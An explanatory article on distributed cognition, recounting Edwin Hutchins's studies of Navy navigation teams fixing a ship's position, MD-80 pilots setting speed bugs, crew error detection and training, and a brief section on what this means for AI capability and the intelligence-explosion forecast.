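# Distributed cognition: how crews, teams and institutions solve problems, and whether AI can do without them

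## What distributed cognition claims and where it came from

Distributed cognition is an approach to studying thinking that treats a group of people, their tools and their working routines as a single system for processing information. Edwin Hutchins, an American anthropologist and cognitive scientist, developed it largely from fieldwork aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s and set it out in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Its best-known cases are a navigation team fixing a ship's position and two pilots landing an airliner. Hutchins argued that remembering and calculating in such cases are spread across several people, their instruments and time, so studying any one person's mind would not explain the performance. The approach came out of cognitive science and kept much of that field's language, but set out to revise its older picture of thinking.

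### Thinking inside one head

Until the 1950s, behaviourism dominated psychology in North America, and behaviourists studied only observable stimuli and responses. Around 1956, the psychologist George Miller, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the founders of artificial intelligence, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, began to explain behaviour by what happens between stimulus and response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996), the new field's central hypothesis is that thinking consists of representational structures in the mind and computations that operate on them.

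A representation is something inside the system that stands for something else, such as an image of a street or a remembered number. Somebody who adds 27 and 45 in their head holds both numbers in memory, adds 7 and 5, keeps the 2, carries the 1 and gets 72. If they forget the carried 1, they get 62. A cognitive psychologist explains both answers by what the person was holding in mind and what they did with it.

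Many researchers went further and held that the mind literally is a computing system. They likened it to a Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, this view was central to cognitive science in the 1960s and 1970s and was long orthodox. Rival theories have since challenged it, though according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science it remains the main paradigm.

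Tools and other people had only a minor place in this picture. In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a sceptical 1998 review of Hutchins's book, Shalizi summed up the orthodox position that thinking happens in the brain, that notes and other outside symbols make people seem to have better memories than they do, and that a collective effort is one more environment in which individuals apply their usual problem-solving methods.

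### From the engine room to the bridge

Anthropologists had made a similar choice. In 1957 Ward Goodenough defined a society's culture as whatever a person has to know or believe in order to behave acceptably to its members. He added, in a passage that Levinson quotes in *Culture as cognitive technology* (2024), that culture "does not consist of things, people, behavior, or emotions". Cognitive anthropologists therefore set out to learn what was in people's heads, mostly by studying language. They had some successes, such as finding evidence that different societies classify plants and animals by common principles. But Bender, Hutchins and Medin later described a drawback of Goodenough's definition in *Anthropology in Cognitive Science* (2010), which was that it treated the social and material worlds as things people think about, and no longer as things they think with.

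Hutchins came from this field. His research page, *Studying Cognition in the Wild*, dates his first project, in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, to 1975 and 1976, and his work on training for the Navy's steam-propulsion crews to the years from 1980. For that work he spent most of a week in November 1980 aboard a Navy ship, among the boilers and pumps, studying what the operators knew. For the last hours of the voyage, as the ship came down Puget Sound to Seattle, he went up to the navigation bridge for fresh air and a view. He justified the visit as a chance to see the source of the flurry of engine orders that always strained the crew below as a ship neared the dock. He logged 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes, but it was the navigation team that held his attention.

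Hutchins came back to it in the summer of 1984, when his employer, a Navy laboratory in San Diego, let him choose his own research. He was an experienced racing navigator and talked his way onto a ship's bridge. He still planned to study individuals, but in their normal surroundings instead of a laboratory. By his own account, he saw only after his first period at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over the team.

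Hutchins opens the book that followed by criticizing his own discipline, cognitive anthropology. He argued that it had neglected society by treating knowledge as something an individual has, and neglected practice by relying on what people could put into words. Interviews and word lists miss skill, and they miss what the surroundings contribute while someone is using it. Hutchins allowed that the field may have needed these restrictions to get started, but by the 1990s he thought they had become a burden. He called the alternative "cognition in the wild", meaning the study of thinking in ordinary working life, as opposed to thinking held captive in the psychologist's laboratory.

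### The same questions, a larger system

Cognitive scientists ask what form information takes inside a person and what operations transform it, combine it and pass it on. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins argued that one can ask the same questions, with very little adjustment, about an airliner's cockpit, treating the pilots and instruments together as one system. The questions are in some ways easier to answer there. A psychologist has to infer what a pilot has in mind from careful experiments, while anybody sitting in the cockpit can see the dial, read the card and hear one pilot call a number to the other. Hutchins could therefore describe how the cockpit stores a speed without taking any position on what goes on inside either pilot's head.

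Hutchins (2001), in *Cognition, Distributed*, named two principles that distinguish the approach. Researchers may choose where to draw the boundary of the system they study, and they may count more as cognitive than the handling of symbols or the activity of networks inside one person. Following the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, he held that the boundary should leave out nothing the explanation needs, which usually means drawing it where little information crosses. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, granted that the right boundary is sometimes a single person. They argued that whether a process is cognitive does not depend on whether it happens in one brain or among several.

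The name "distributed cognition" dates from the mid-1980s, but related ideas are older. The sociologist Maurice Halbwachs argued in 1925 that memory makes no sense as the property of an isolated individual, and the anthropologist John Roberts suggested in 1964 that a community's social organisation works as a kind of architecture for what it knows. Simon himself, one of the founders of the classical picture, described organisations as adaptive cognitive systems in 1958, in work with James March. Hutchins thought the new part was the attention to materials, meaning the paper, dials and voices that hold the information at each moment and the physical steps that carry it from one to the next. He did not claim to have discovered that organisations process information.

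### A kitchen and its order slips

The vocabulary is easier to learn from a restaurant than from a warship. A waiter takes an order at table six for a well-done steak, a rare steak and a piece of fish. The waiter writes it on a slip and clips the slip to the right-hand end of a rail above the counter. A person at the counter, called the expediter in many kitchens, reads it aloud. The grill cook repeats the order and starts the well-done steak. The rare steak and the fish go on some minutes later. When all three plates are on the counter, the expediter checks them against the slip, sends them out and takes the slip down.

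The *unit of analysis* is the system whose information processing one wants to explain. To explain why a steak ordered rare came out grey, it may be enough to study the grill cook. But explaining how three dishes with different cooking times reached the table hot together requires studying the whole kitchen, because no single cook made that happen.

A *representational state* is an arrangement of a medium that carries information used in the task. The order for table six exists first as speech, then as pencil marks, then as speech again and as a cook's memory. Hutchins describes computation as the movement of representational state from one medium to another. This description fits steps inside a head as well as outside it.

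The slip and the rail are *artifacts*, made objects that store or transform information. The rail stores something nobody wrote down, since the position of the slips shows which table has waited longest. Someone who writes a thing down and reads it later has swapped a task of remembering for a task of writing and reading, which calls on other skills. For this reason Hutchins, following the psychologists Michael Cole and Peg Griffin, thought it slightly wrong to say that artifacts like these strengthen the cooks' memories.

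Expediter is a *role*, a position with set duties and powers that different people can fill. If the usual expediter is ill, someone else stands at the counter and the kitchen still works, though perhaps a little worse. The *procedure* is the prescribed order of steps that connects roles and artifacts. In the kitchen, every dish needs a slip, and the staff call the order, repeat it, check the plates and then take the slip down.

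Hutchins used an even simpler example in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (2013). When people queue at a counter, the positions of their bodies record the order in which they arrived. Nobody has to memorise it, and each person's record disappears when they leave the line.

One can describe almost anything in these terms, and Hutchins came to insist on it. By 2013 he was calling distributed cognition a perspective on all thinking, one that makes no empirical claims and that no experiment could refute. Even a single brain counts as a distributed system, since it consists of many interacting neurons. He contrasted this perspective with the thesis of the extended mind, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. They held that a person's mind sometimes extends beyond the body into the surroundings, a claim that could be true of one episode of thinking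 and false of another. Hutchins's perspective may still be a good guide to what to study, but explaining what groups can do requires more definite claims.

### Three claims under one name

Hollan and colleagues asked three questions about groups: how taking part in a group changes individual minds, how a group's abilities differ from its members', and how a group can carry out processes that we normally attribute to one mind. People discussing distributed cognition often don't separate the answers, although it is possible to accept one and reject another.

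The least disputed claim is that groups affect how individuals think. Bender and colleagues reviewed a good deal of evidence for it. For example, children's memories of their own lives depend on how their parents talk to them, which varies from one culture to another. This evidence is largely compatible with the classical picture, because the thinking can still take place inside each person's head even if culture changes how that person thinks.

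A separate claim is that groups have abilities their members lack. Hutchins argued for this by analogy with the division of labour. A group that organises its physical work well gets results one would not expect from its members' strength, and he thought the same must hold for mental work. He wrote that, depending on their organisation, groups "must have cognitive properties that are not predictable" from the properties of the individuals. The "must" rests on the analogy, and the sentence combines a claim about abilities with a claim about predictability. A kitchen can serve eighty people in an evening, which no cook could do alone, yet somebody who knew the cooks, the order slips and the rules might predict this quite well. The claim about abilities requires only that organisation makes a difference that individual talent does not account for.

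Even on the ship, Shalizi pointed out, one person can fix the position alone if not too rushed, so the team's advantage near shore is that it can do so every few minutes. The team also does this without any of the up to ten people involved being aware at any moment of everything that is going on, as Bazerman observed in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996). Hutchins himself warned that two heads are not always better than one, and in his computer simulations of groups, more communication sometimes made the result worse.

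The boldest claim is that groups themselves think. Hutchins called the navigation team a cognitive and computational system and meant it as more than a figure of speech. The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing in the same symposium, read him as showing that thinking belongs to the team, so that it makes no sense for any one sailor to say "I compute". Shalizi disagreed. He considered the chart on the bridge an external aid for the quartermaster who used it, not an idea in the mind of the ship, and he found nothing in the book that looked like a representation without a particular person to assign it to. Whether groups have minds is a dispute with its own literature, but one can accept that groups do what their members cannot without taking a side in it. Shalizi held roughly this position, in that he agreed that thinking can be a collective activity but denied that societies have thoughts.

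### The question for AI

The claim about abilities matters most for AI, and Shalizi illustrated its scale with an imagined American town of 200,000 people. The town has a hospital, schools, factories, insurance offices, a fire department and paved roads, all run just badly enough that residents grumble. Running even one of these institutions that well, he wrote, would have taken the full attention of the ablest Roman governor. The townspeople run all of them at once, though they are an ordinary sample of humanity. He attributed the difference to mass literacy, the sheer number of administrators, and inherited techniques such as files, forms, standard procedures and defined jobs. The example involves no measurements, but if it is even roughly right, comparing an AI system with one clever person leaves out much of what people can do.

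This point bears on the forecast of an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. Each generation would help build a more capable successor, and the cycle might eventually run much faster than human researchers could drive it. But AI research is also the work of organised groups, with shared code, budgets, meetings and people who can approve an experiment.

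If much human competence lies in organised groups, AI might match it in three ways. A single system might be capable enough to do without the organisation, much as a fast enough navigator could do without a team. AI systems might join existing institutions, fill roles in them and draw on their records and authority. They might also rebuild the organisation out of AI agents, which are models set up to take many steps toward a goal using tools, with their own roles, artifacts and procedures.

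## How a ship's crew computes its position and a cockpit remembers its speeds

Near land, a large ship can run aground within minutes if its crew loses track of its position. Navigators therefore repeatedly sight landmarks and mark the ship's position on a chart. They call this piloting, which the handbook chapter *Introduction To Marine Navigation* defines as frequent or constant checking of position against nearby features. Hutchins watched Navy crews do it in the 1980s with paper charts and hand tools, before satellite receivers automated most of the work. On an amphibious helicopter carrier he calls the *Palau*, the team went through the whole routine about every three minutes on the way through San Diego harbour.

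One person navigated on the open sea. A team took over when the ship entered or left port because, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*, the calculations could then be too much for any one person.

### One turn of the fix cycle

Hutchins called the routine the fix cycle. Suppose, for example, that a ship is heading north-east toward a harbour at 10 knots, or 10 nautical miles an hour (a nautical mile is 1,852 metres). A lighthouse, a water tower and a chimney are each two nautical miles away. Their bearings (directions in degrees clockwise from north) are 010, 070 and 130.

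The cycle starts at the chart table, where a sailor acting as plotter chooses landmarks for the next fix. Each landmark gives one line on the chart, and the ship should be where the lines cross. Lines that meet at a narrow angle give a poor fix, because a small error in one of them moves the crossing a long way. Hutchins, in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, describes navigators looking at the spot where the ship should be next and naming sets of landmarks whose lines would cross there steeply. In this example, every pair of lines crosses at 60 degrees, the best arrangement for three lines. The plotter has turned printed symbols into imagined lines and then into three spoken names, which go over a telephone circuit to two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship.

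Each bearing taker has an alidade, a telescopic sight that turns above a compass scale. The ship's gyrocompass keeps the scale lined up with true north. When the signal comes over the phone, the bearing taker on the left puts the sight's hairline on the lighthouse and reads 010. The one on the right does the same for the water tower and the chimney. This turns a direction in the physical world into the hairline's position on a scale, and then into a number. Seifert and Hutchins point out that the bearing taker need not think of the number as a direction and can treat it as three digits to read off and pass on.

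The bearing takers speak their numbers into the phone. On the bridge, a recorder writes each number in the bearing log and repeats it aloud. This transfers the number unchanged from speech, which is gone in a second, to writing that anybody on the bridge can consult later.

The plotter, standing beside the recorder, sets the number on a hoey, the crew's name for a protractor with a long arm. *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* (Hutchins, 2010) describes how the tool works. The plotter turns the arm to 010, which makes the number an angle again, and lays the hoey on the chart so that the arm passes through the printed lighthouse and the base lines up with the chart's north. Then the plotter turns the angle into a line by drawing a short pencil mark near where the ship ought to be. The ship must lie on this line, because the lighthouse would have a different bearing from anywhere off it. The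 lines for the tower and the chimney cross the first one, and the point where they cross is the fix. Meanwhile, another sailor measures and records the depth of water under the ship so the navigator can compare it with the depths printed on the chart.

A ship at 10 knots moves about 300 metres a minute, so the fix is out of date by the time the plotter has drawn the third line. The plotter therefore works out where the ship is going. In the three minutes since the last fix, the ship has covered half a nautical mile, or about 1,000 yards. The plotter opens a pair of dividers until the points rest on the two fixes, carries them to the yard scale, reads 1,000 and ignores the last two zeros to get the ship's speed, 10 knots.

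Navigators call this the three-minute rule. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is very nearly a twentieth of a nautical mile, so the number of hundreds of yards a ship travels in three minutes is about equal to its speed in nautical miles per hour. Because a nautical mile is about 2,025 yards rather than 2,000, the rule gives a speed about one per cent too high, which makes no difference here.

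The plotter uses the course and speed to mark where the ship should be at the next fix, half a mile further north-east. This is dead reckoning, and it leaves out wind, current and steering error, any of which can carry the ship away from the mark. The plotter also uses the projected position to choose landmarks for the next fix. After six minutes on this course, the lighthouse and the chimney will lie almost in opposite directions, and their bearing lines would cross at less than 7 degrees, too small an angle for a reliable fix. The plotter has to replace one of them before then.

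### A wrong number on the chart

Two lines are enough to fix a position, but Seifert and Hutchins explain that crews draw a third because it makes mistakes visible. Suppose the bearing taker on the right misreads the water tower by 3 degrees and reports 073. At a range of two nautical miles, the line shifts by 2 × sin 3°, or about 0.1 nautical mile, and passes about 200 metres to one side of the ship. If the plotter drew only that line and one other, they would cross in the wrong place with no sign of an error. With all three on the chart, the lines enclose a triangle about 200 metres high. On a 1:20,000 chart, the triangle is about a centimetre high, which the plotter would easily notice.

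The plotter can tell from such a triangle that something is wrong, but not what. Here the ship is at one corner, where the two good lines meet, and a plotter who marked the middle of the triangle would be about 130 metres out. If all three readings had been careful but the compass was off by 3 degrees, the lines from these landmarks would enclose a triangle of the same size, but the ship would be outside it, about 260 metres from the middle. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Instantaneous Position Plotter and Course Indicator* (1908) includes a rule for finding the ship when the compass is at fault. The ship lies on the same side of all three lines, as seen by an observer facing each landmark in turn, and its distance from each line is proportional to its distance from that landmark. To find out which kind of error has occurred, somebody has to check the work of the people and instruments that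 produced the lines.

### How easy steps add up to a hard computation

In a 1990 passage that Blomberg quotes in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Hutchins wrote that each transformation in this cycle "is a trivial task for the person who performs it." Put in the proper order, he wrote, these tasks make up the computation of the ship's position. He used "computation" in his usual broad sense, to mean passing representational state from one medium to another, in this case from the alidade to the chart.

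Other people solved part of the problem in advance. Surveyors worked out where the lighthouse stands, and printers put it on the chart. Most nautical charts use Mercator's projection, which preserves angles, so a plotter can draw a bearing with a protractor and a pencil. Without such a chart, the same step would take trigonometry. In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, Bazerman wrote that understanding what a sailor on the bridge is doing requires working out what centuries of history have built into the tools.

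Finding the ship's speed works the same way on a smaller scale. Navigators can divide distance by time on paper or with a calculator. They also have special slide rules, and nomograms, which are printed scales laid out so that a straight line across them gives the answer. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* summarises the 1990 chapter in which Hutchins compared these methods. He concluded that such tools change the task into one where the answer, or the way to it, is apparent. A navigator who uses the three-minute rule does no division, but the rule works only if the crew takes its fixes three minutes apart.

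The sailors' work takes more skill than "trivial" suggests, and Hutchins came close to saying so himself. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* he admits that he wrote almost nothing in *Cognition in the Wild* about what the navigators did with their bodies. Carrying dividers across a chart without changing their span takes practice, and he later suggested that a navigator may notice an odd distance from an unusual stretch in the fingers before seeing it in the numbers. He also found in his recordings that navigators produce a line of position in five ways. They picture it while looking at the chart, sketch it with a finger in the air half a metre above the paper, trace it on the surface, lay the hoey roughly in place to see what a slightly different line would do, or draw it in pencil. Only the pencil line is officially part of the task, so a list of the official steps would leave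 out much of how the work gets done.

According to *The American Practical Navigator*, a navigator on a civilian ship must often take the bearings and plot them alone, marking them directly on the chart without a recorder or a bearing book. One person then does most of the steps that a team would share. The chart, the instruments and the order of the steps provide much of what makes the problem solvable, and a lone navigator has them too.

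Blomberg agrees that the team computes, but asks why anyone should call the computation cognitive. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa are willing to call such systems naturally occurring computation, but they think that cognition, as a matter of fact, happens only in brains. Robert Rupert, another philosopher, thinks that calling the systems cognitive adds nothing to the explanation. Hutchins's account of how the position gets onto the chart needs only the term "computation".

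### The speeds for landing an MD-80

In his 1995 cockpit study, Hutchins applied the same method to memory aboard the MD-80, a mid-sized airliner with two pilots. The smooth wing it has in cruise cannot hold it up at landing speeds, so as the aircraft slows, the crew extends panels called slats along the front edge of the wing and flaps along the back. These enlarge the wing and let it fly more slowly. If the pilots slow down too far before extending them, the wing stalls and the aircraft suddenly loses height. Extending them too early, at high speed, puts heavy loads on the panels. Pilots therefore have to make each change close to the minimum safe speed for the wing's current shape. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so every landing needs its own set.

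The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft while the *pilot not flying* handles the radio, the systems and the checklists. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is still little to do, the pilot not flying reads the gross weight from a display on the fuel panel, which is 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's example. A booklet in the cockpit has a card for each weight, usually in steps of 2,000 pounds. The pilot opens it to the card for 122,000 pounds, which lists eight speeds, and puts it where both pilots can see it. Because the weight and the speeds are on the same card, a pilot who picks the right weight also gets the right speeds.

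Each pilot's airspeed dial has four sliding markers on its rim, called speed bugs. The pilot not flying reads the speeds aloud, the pilot flying repeats them, and both set their markers at 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. The first three are the lowest safe speeds for manoeuvring, with 227 for when the slats and flaps are retracted, 177 for when only the slats are extended, and 152 for when the slats are extended and the flaps are at 15 degrees. The fourth, 128, is the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees.

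The aircraft starts slowing down ten or fifteen minutes later. As the speed needle nears the 227 marker, the pilot flying calls for the slats, and the other pilot moves the flap handle to the matching label. Neither has to recall or even read the number 227. On the final approach, the checklist requires each pilot to compare their markers with the other's and with the card, and to confirm aloud that they match. At 500 feet, the pilot not flying calls out the height, the rate of descent and the difference from the target speed, such as "plus four" for four knots too fast. The pilot flying can then hear the speed while looking at something else.

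A fifth marker, in orange, shows the target speed. Its base covers about ten knots of the scale, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target and nobody has to subtract. The designer of the similar dial in Boeing's 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the marker was that wide so that it would never hide more than one large tick, and pilots discovered for themselves that they could use the width to check their speed.

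### In what sense the cockpit remembers

Hutchins called this process the cockpit's memory because the crew creates a representation inside the cockpit, saves it, and uses it later to organise what they do. The booklet lasts for the life of the aircraft, the marker settings for one approach, and a spoken number for a moment. The open card also records which weight the pilots chose, so either of them can check it at a glance.

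With the markers set, the pilot judges whether a needle is close to a marker instead of remembering a speed and comparing it with a reading. Hutchins therefore thought it was a mistake to call the markers a memory aid, as people in aviation commonly do. Much the same reasoning applies to the cooks and their order slips.

The pilots still have to match the weight to a card, hold each speed in mind while they look for it on the scale, and count ticks where the scale has no printed number. Hutchins thought that swapping digits was probably the most frequent error at this stage. Nothing on the dial shows that slats come out near 227, so the pilots have to know what each marker means. They also have to look at the right moment, listen when the other pilot speaks, and have some idea from experience whether a speed is normal for the weight. Hutchins suspected that they also partly remember the speeds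 in the ordinary way, though he had no evidence of how well or for how long.

Studying the whole cockpit reveals things that studying either pilot's memory would miss, even if, as a sceptic might say, the two pilots are just remembering their speeds with the help of good notes. Suppose the pilot not flying opens the booklet at 112,000 pounds by mistake. All the speeds will be too low, but both sets of markers will still match each other and the card, so the crew will complete the checklist without noticing. To catch the mistake, somebody has to compare the weight on the card with the weight on the fuel panel. Hutchins noticed that the panel sits a few inches above the card's usual place, which makes this easy. A good safety engineer with no opinion about cognition might find the same weak point, but only by looking at the cockpit as a whole.

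### What watching routine work leaves open

Hutchins showed that an observer can trace a bearing or a speed from its source to its use, and that much of this process happens outside anyone's head. He did not measure how reliable these systems are. In more than 100 flights as an observer in airline cockpits, he never saw a crew fail to compute and set the approach speeds, though he added that crews sometimes do fail, with results that can make headlines. By a common statistical rule of thumb, 100 flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, which would be far too high for an airline. Accident records would be better evidence of reliability than observations of more uneventful landings.

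Hutchins called his account of the cockpit "somewhat stylized". He based it on an airline's manual, his own flights and recordings of crews in simulators, but left out extended examples from actual observations to spare readers the technical detail. The account shows more clearly which checks a crew can make than how often crews make them. He thought it was probably impossible to predict how many additional checks a mandatory check would prompt.

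A mariner in the gCaptain forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation* offers some informal confirmation of Hutchins's 1990 account of ship navigation, writing that it matches what they saw on US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. They add that it leaves out a second team, which plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and as a backup if visibility dropped. Another member replied that the book does mention the place where this team worked. The radar team matters for judging how much the visual team contributed, because if the radar plot was always ready, losing the visual team for ten minutes might have done the ship little harm. Watching both teams work on a clear day would not show whether that was so.

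A description of one working arrangement can't show how much each part contributes. Hutchins reasoned that pilots without markers would have more to remember, which is surely right, but he did not compare crews with and without them. The closest thing to a comparison came when manufacturers replaced round airspeed dials with tapes, which show the speed on a straight scale. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, a report for NASA, Hutchins granted that the tapes are accurate and readable. But a round dial let pilots see where their speed lay in the aircraft's whole range, even from the corner of an eye, while a tape had to be looked at directly and still did not show the whole range. Many pilots told researchers that they were uncomfortable with the tapes but could not explain why, and investigators had linked at least one fatal accident to a crew losing track of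 its speed while using a tape. Complaints and a single accident are weak evidence, but they are consistent with what Hutchins would have predicted.

On a normal day it is also hard to tell what each crew member understands. A bearing taker who knows how the plotter will use the bearing and one who only reads digits off a scale will both report 070, and the difference may not show until the compass fails.

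## How crews catch errors, train newcomers and reorganise after a breakdown

Seifert and Hutchins watched and recorded navigation teams on several Navy ships. The teams made many mistakes, more than the researchers had expected, but teammates caught nearly all of them. An officer who saw only the finished position fixes would not have suspected how often the work went wrong. "Nearly all" is the researchers' judgement, since they gave no figures and may have missed some of the errors that the crews also missed.

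They thought such errors were unavoidable, partly because people get tired or distracted and partly because experienced sailors leave and beginners replace them. A school can teach someone to use an alidade, but people mostly learn to work with the rest of a team by doing it. A crew therefore has to train its newcomers while bringing the ship in, so some people on the bridge will always be doing jobs they have not yet mastered.

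### What it takes to notice a mistake

Seifert and Hutchins listed four conditions for detecting an error. Someone must have *access* to the error or some sign of it. They need enough *knowledge* of the process, or a firm enough expectation of the result, to see that something is wrong. They must also be paying *attention* at the time and have a suitable *perspective*, because people with different jobs look for different things in the same number.

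Suppose a bearing taker reports 170 for a water tower that actually bears 070. The bearing taker has the first chance to catch the mistake and knows the tower is not almost due south, but is only reading off digits. The plotter has to treat the number as a direction, and will see while drawing the line that it goes nowhere near the other two bearing lines. Drawing the line is already the plotter's job, so this check takes no extra attention.

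To help bearing takers catch more of these mistakes themselves, Seifert and Hutchins suggested showing the whole circle of directions at the sight instead of a small part of it, as a reminder of what the digits mean. But they noted that someone who expects a particular reading may be more inclined to see it.

Of the conditions for catching errors, attention is the one a crew most easily loses. People caught many errors just by monitoring their neighbours' work, which they could do only if they could see or hear it. Seifert and Hutchins called the part of the work that a person can observe their "horizon of observation". A wide horizon helps people catch errors but also distracts them. Under a heavy workload, people make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for noticing other people's.

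### Careers that follow the data

A sailor joining the team starts with the simplest work, gathering data, and moves on to the harder work of processing it. Bearings pass through these jobs in the same order, from the sight to the log to the chart. A plotter who receives a bearing that looks wrong has therefore usually done the job that produced it, and can guess how the mistake was made. Seifert and Hutchins thought this match between careers and data was probably accidental, though very useful. In the 1990 chapter that AcaWiki summarises, Hutchins attributed much of the team's robustness to this overlap in knowledge. He also found that the real division of labour looked little like the official one, because people kept helping with each other's tasks.

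Experience helps most in working out why somebody made a mistake. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice measured how far the ship travelled in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. A more experienced quartermaster looked at the chart and pointed out that the ship could not keep going west to that mark and still be back by four.

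The paper does not give the distances, but suppose the ship was making 10 knots and was already 10 miles out at noon. The novice's mark would be 40 miles from the harbour, so the ship would reach it at three o'clock and get home at seven. The right method is to start with the four hours available, subtract the hour needed to get home from the present position, and halve the remaining three. The ship can then go west for an hour and a half, turn round 25 miles out, and arrive at four. The novice had correctly solved a different problem, how far away a ship can be at noon and still get home by four if it starts back at once. Someone who recognises this can explain the one missing step instead of teaching the whole calculation again.

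Such help was not always available, because the person who caught an error had their own work to do. Sometimes the only feedback was a complaint or an order to do better. When a correction was more informative, everyone within earshot could learn from it, including people who would later have to catch the same mistake in others.

### The evaluator

Some ships gave one qualified navigator, the evaluator, the job of watching the others. The evaluator checked how the team was working and whether its results matched the ship's actual surroundings, without taking bearings or drawing lines on the chart. Seifert and Hutchins compared this role to that of a ship's captain or the senior captain of an airliner, who also monitors other people's work.

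A team that assigns a skilled person to be an evaluator loses that person's help with the calculations. With that help it might make fewer errors, but it might also catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a team with an evaluator makes 20 errors in an hour and catches 90 per cent of them, which leaves two. If the evaluator helped with the calculations, the team might make only 15 errors but catch 80 per cent, which leaves three. With slightly different numbers, fewer errors would remain if the evaluator helped, and Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to measure the quantities involved. They also noted that an evaluator who takes no part in the calculations often finds an error later than someone doing them could have.

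### The compass fails

These arrangements deal with mistakes in a familiar procedure. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) described what happened when the procedure itself stopped working. He was on the bridge of a large ship with a video camera when an engineering breakdown disabled the main gyrocompass as the ship was entering harbour.

Without the gyrocompass to line it up with true north, the bearing taker's sight gave only a relative bearing, the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark, and the crew had to work out which way the bow was pointing from a magnetic compass. A magnetic compass has two known errors. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north in that part of the world. Deviation comes from the interaction of the compass and the ship with the earth's magnetic field. It changes with the ship's heading, and a card near the compass lists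 its value for each one. As Hutchins later set it out, the crew needed this sum for every line on the chart:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

For example, if the compass reads 215, the deviation is 3, the variation is 14 and the landmark is 245 degrees clockwise from the bow, the sum is 477. Subtracting a full circle of 360 leaves a true bearing of 117. Each bearing, which had needed no arithmetic before, now needed three additions and often a subtraction. The crew had to do this three times per fix while the ship moved up a narrow channel.

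Hutchins called the team's search for a way to do this chaotic. Its members tried different ways of doing the calculation and dividing it among themselves. They plotted 38 lines of position, enough for about a dozen fixes, without including the deviation in any of them. The triangles on the chart grew. The plotter swore at them and checked each line for a mistake, but found nothing that explained why they were growing.

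The plotter then began to experiment with the hoey, turning its arm slightly clockwise at one landmark and then at a second to see whether the triangle would shrink. While setting the tool to 120 for the third, the plotter drew a sharp breath, put everything down and went to read the deviation card, which gave a correction of 3 degrees for a south-westerly heading. The plotter came back saying "add three to everything", redrew the lines and got a small triangle.

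The crew also had to settle who would do which part of the sum. If the ship holds its course, the compass heading, deviation and variation are the same for all three landmarks, so one person can add them once to get the ship's true heading, and another can then add each relative bearing as it comes in. This takes five additions per fix instead of nine and lets two people work at once. The team ended up with a stable division of labour that Hutchins thought was the sort one would hope a designer would produce. In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, Bazerman remarked on how quickly the improvised procedures became routine.

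### Who found the solution

Hutchins concluded that the organisation had discovered the solution before any of its members did. He argued that the division of labour arose without anybody reflecting on it, as each person adapted to the apparent demands of their own part of the job. The participants understood the arrangement they had created only afterwards, if at all.

This is plausible for the division of labour but hard to prove. The recordings show what people said and did, but a sailor might have had an idea of how to share the work and acted on it without mentioning it. Hutchins himself thought some of the team's response came from conscious reflection. His evidence also came from only one incident. People who adapt only to what is in front of them may settle on a bad arrangement as easily as a good one, and a single success does not show how often each happens.

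The claim does not hold for the missing deviation. One identifiable person found it, and the sailor timing the bearings at first misunderstood the reason for the extra 3 degrees. Hutchins conceded in 2010 that his analysis in *Cognition in the Wild* had failed to explain this discovery. In *Robust Embodied Navigation*, he describes returning to his videos with the hypothesis that the team adapted well partly because of how navigators use their bodies. He proposed that the feeling of turning the arm clockwise combined with the sight of the scale to suggest a slightly larger number, but he marked the crucial steps of this explanation as speculation.

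Even "discovery" may be too strong a word. Hutchins noted that every navigator already knows about deviation, so one could equally say that the plotter remembered it. The team had the correct value on a card on the bridge and still drew 38 lines without using it. The chart made a real contribution from outside anyone's head by showing that something was wrong, but a trained person had to work out what it was. The incident supports the more modest conclusion that a group can arrive at a good way of sharing work without planning it, while depending on individuals for the knowledge that makes the work correct.

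### When more communication makes a group worse

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins used computer simulations to test whether the crew would have done better if everyone had talked more. He built communities of connectionist networks, which are simple programs made of linked units. Each network tended to settle on an interpretation of a situation whose parts fitted together and then to discount evidence against it, much as people do when they show confirmation bias. The interpretation a network reached on its own depended on its internal links, the evidence available to it and its starting state.

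Hutchins then let the networks influence one another and ran the simulation repeatedly, making the networks more persuasive each time. *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, an extract from the book republished in 2020, reports that the networks rushed in groups to one of the available readings and then hardly responded to new evidence. With less communication, networks that differed at the start were likely to reach different readings, so the community explored more of the possibilities.

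Hutchins said that people could "perhaps" communicate richly enough for this to happen to them. He cited a 1982 experiment in which witnesses to a crime drew up a joint description of the suspect that was more complete than their separate reports but contained significantly more false details. However, Gabriel and O'Connor (2022), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, found that a moderate amount of confirmation bias often helped in such models.

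On the bridge, the two bearing takers stand on opposite sides of the ship and report what they see. If the plotter told them over the phone which numbers to expect, their readings might drift toward those numbers. The triangles that the bearings form on the chart would then get smaller, even though the fixes might be less accurate.

A group whose members disagree still has to act. In *Communications' Role in Hierarchy*, another extract from the book, Hutchins describes the common remedy of giving one person the authority to decide what the situation is. That person may hear the others' evidence first or decide alone. Deciding alone is quicker but ignores whatever the others have noticed.

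### Heed on a flight deck, and a cruise ship off course

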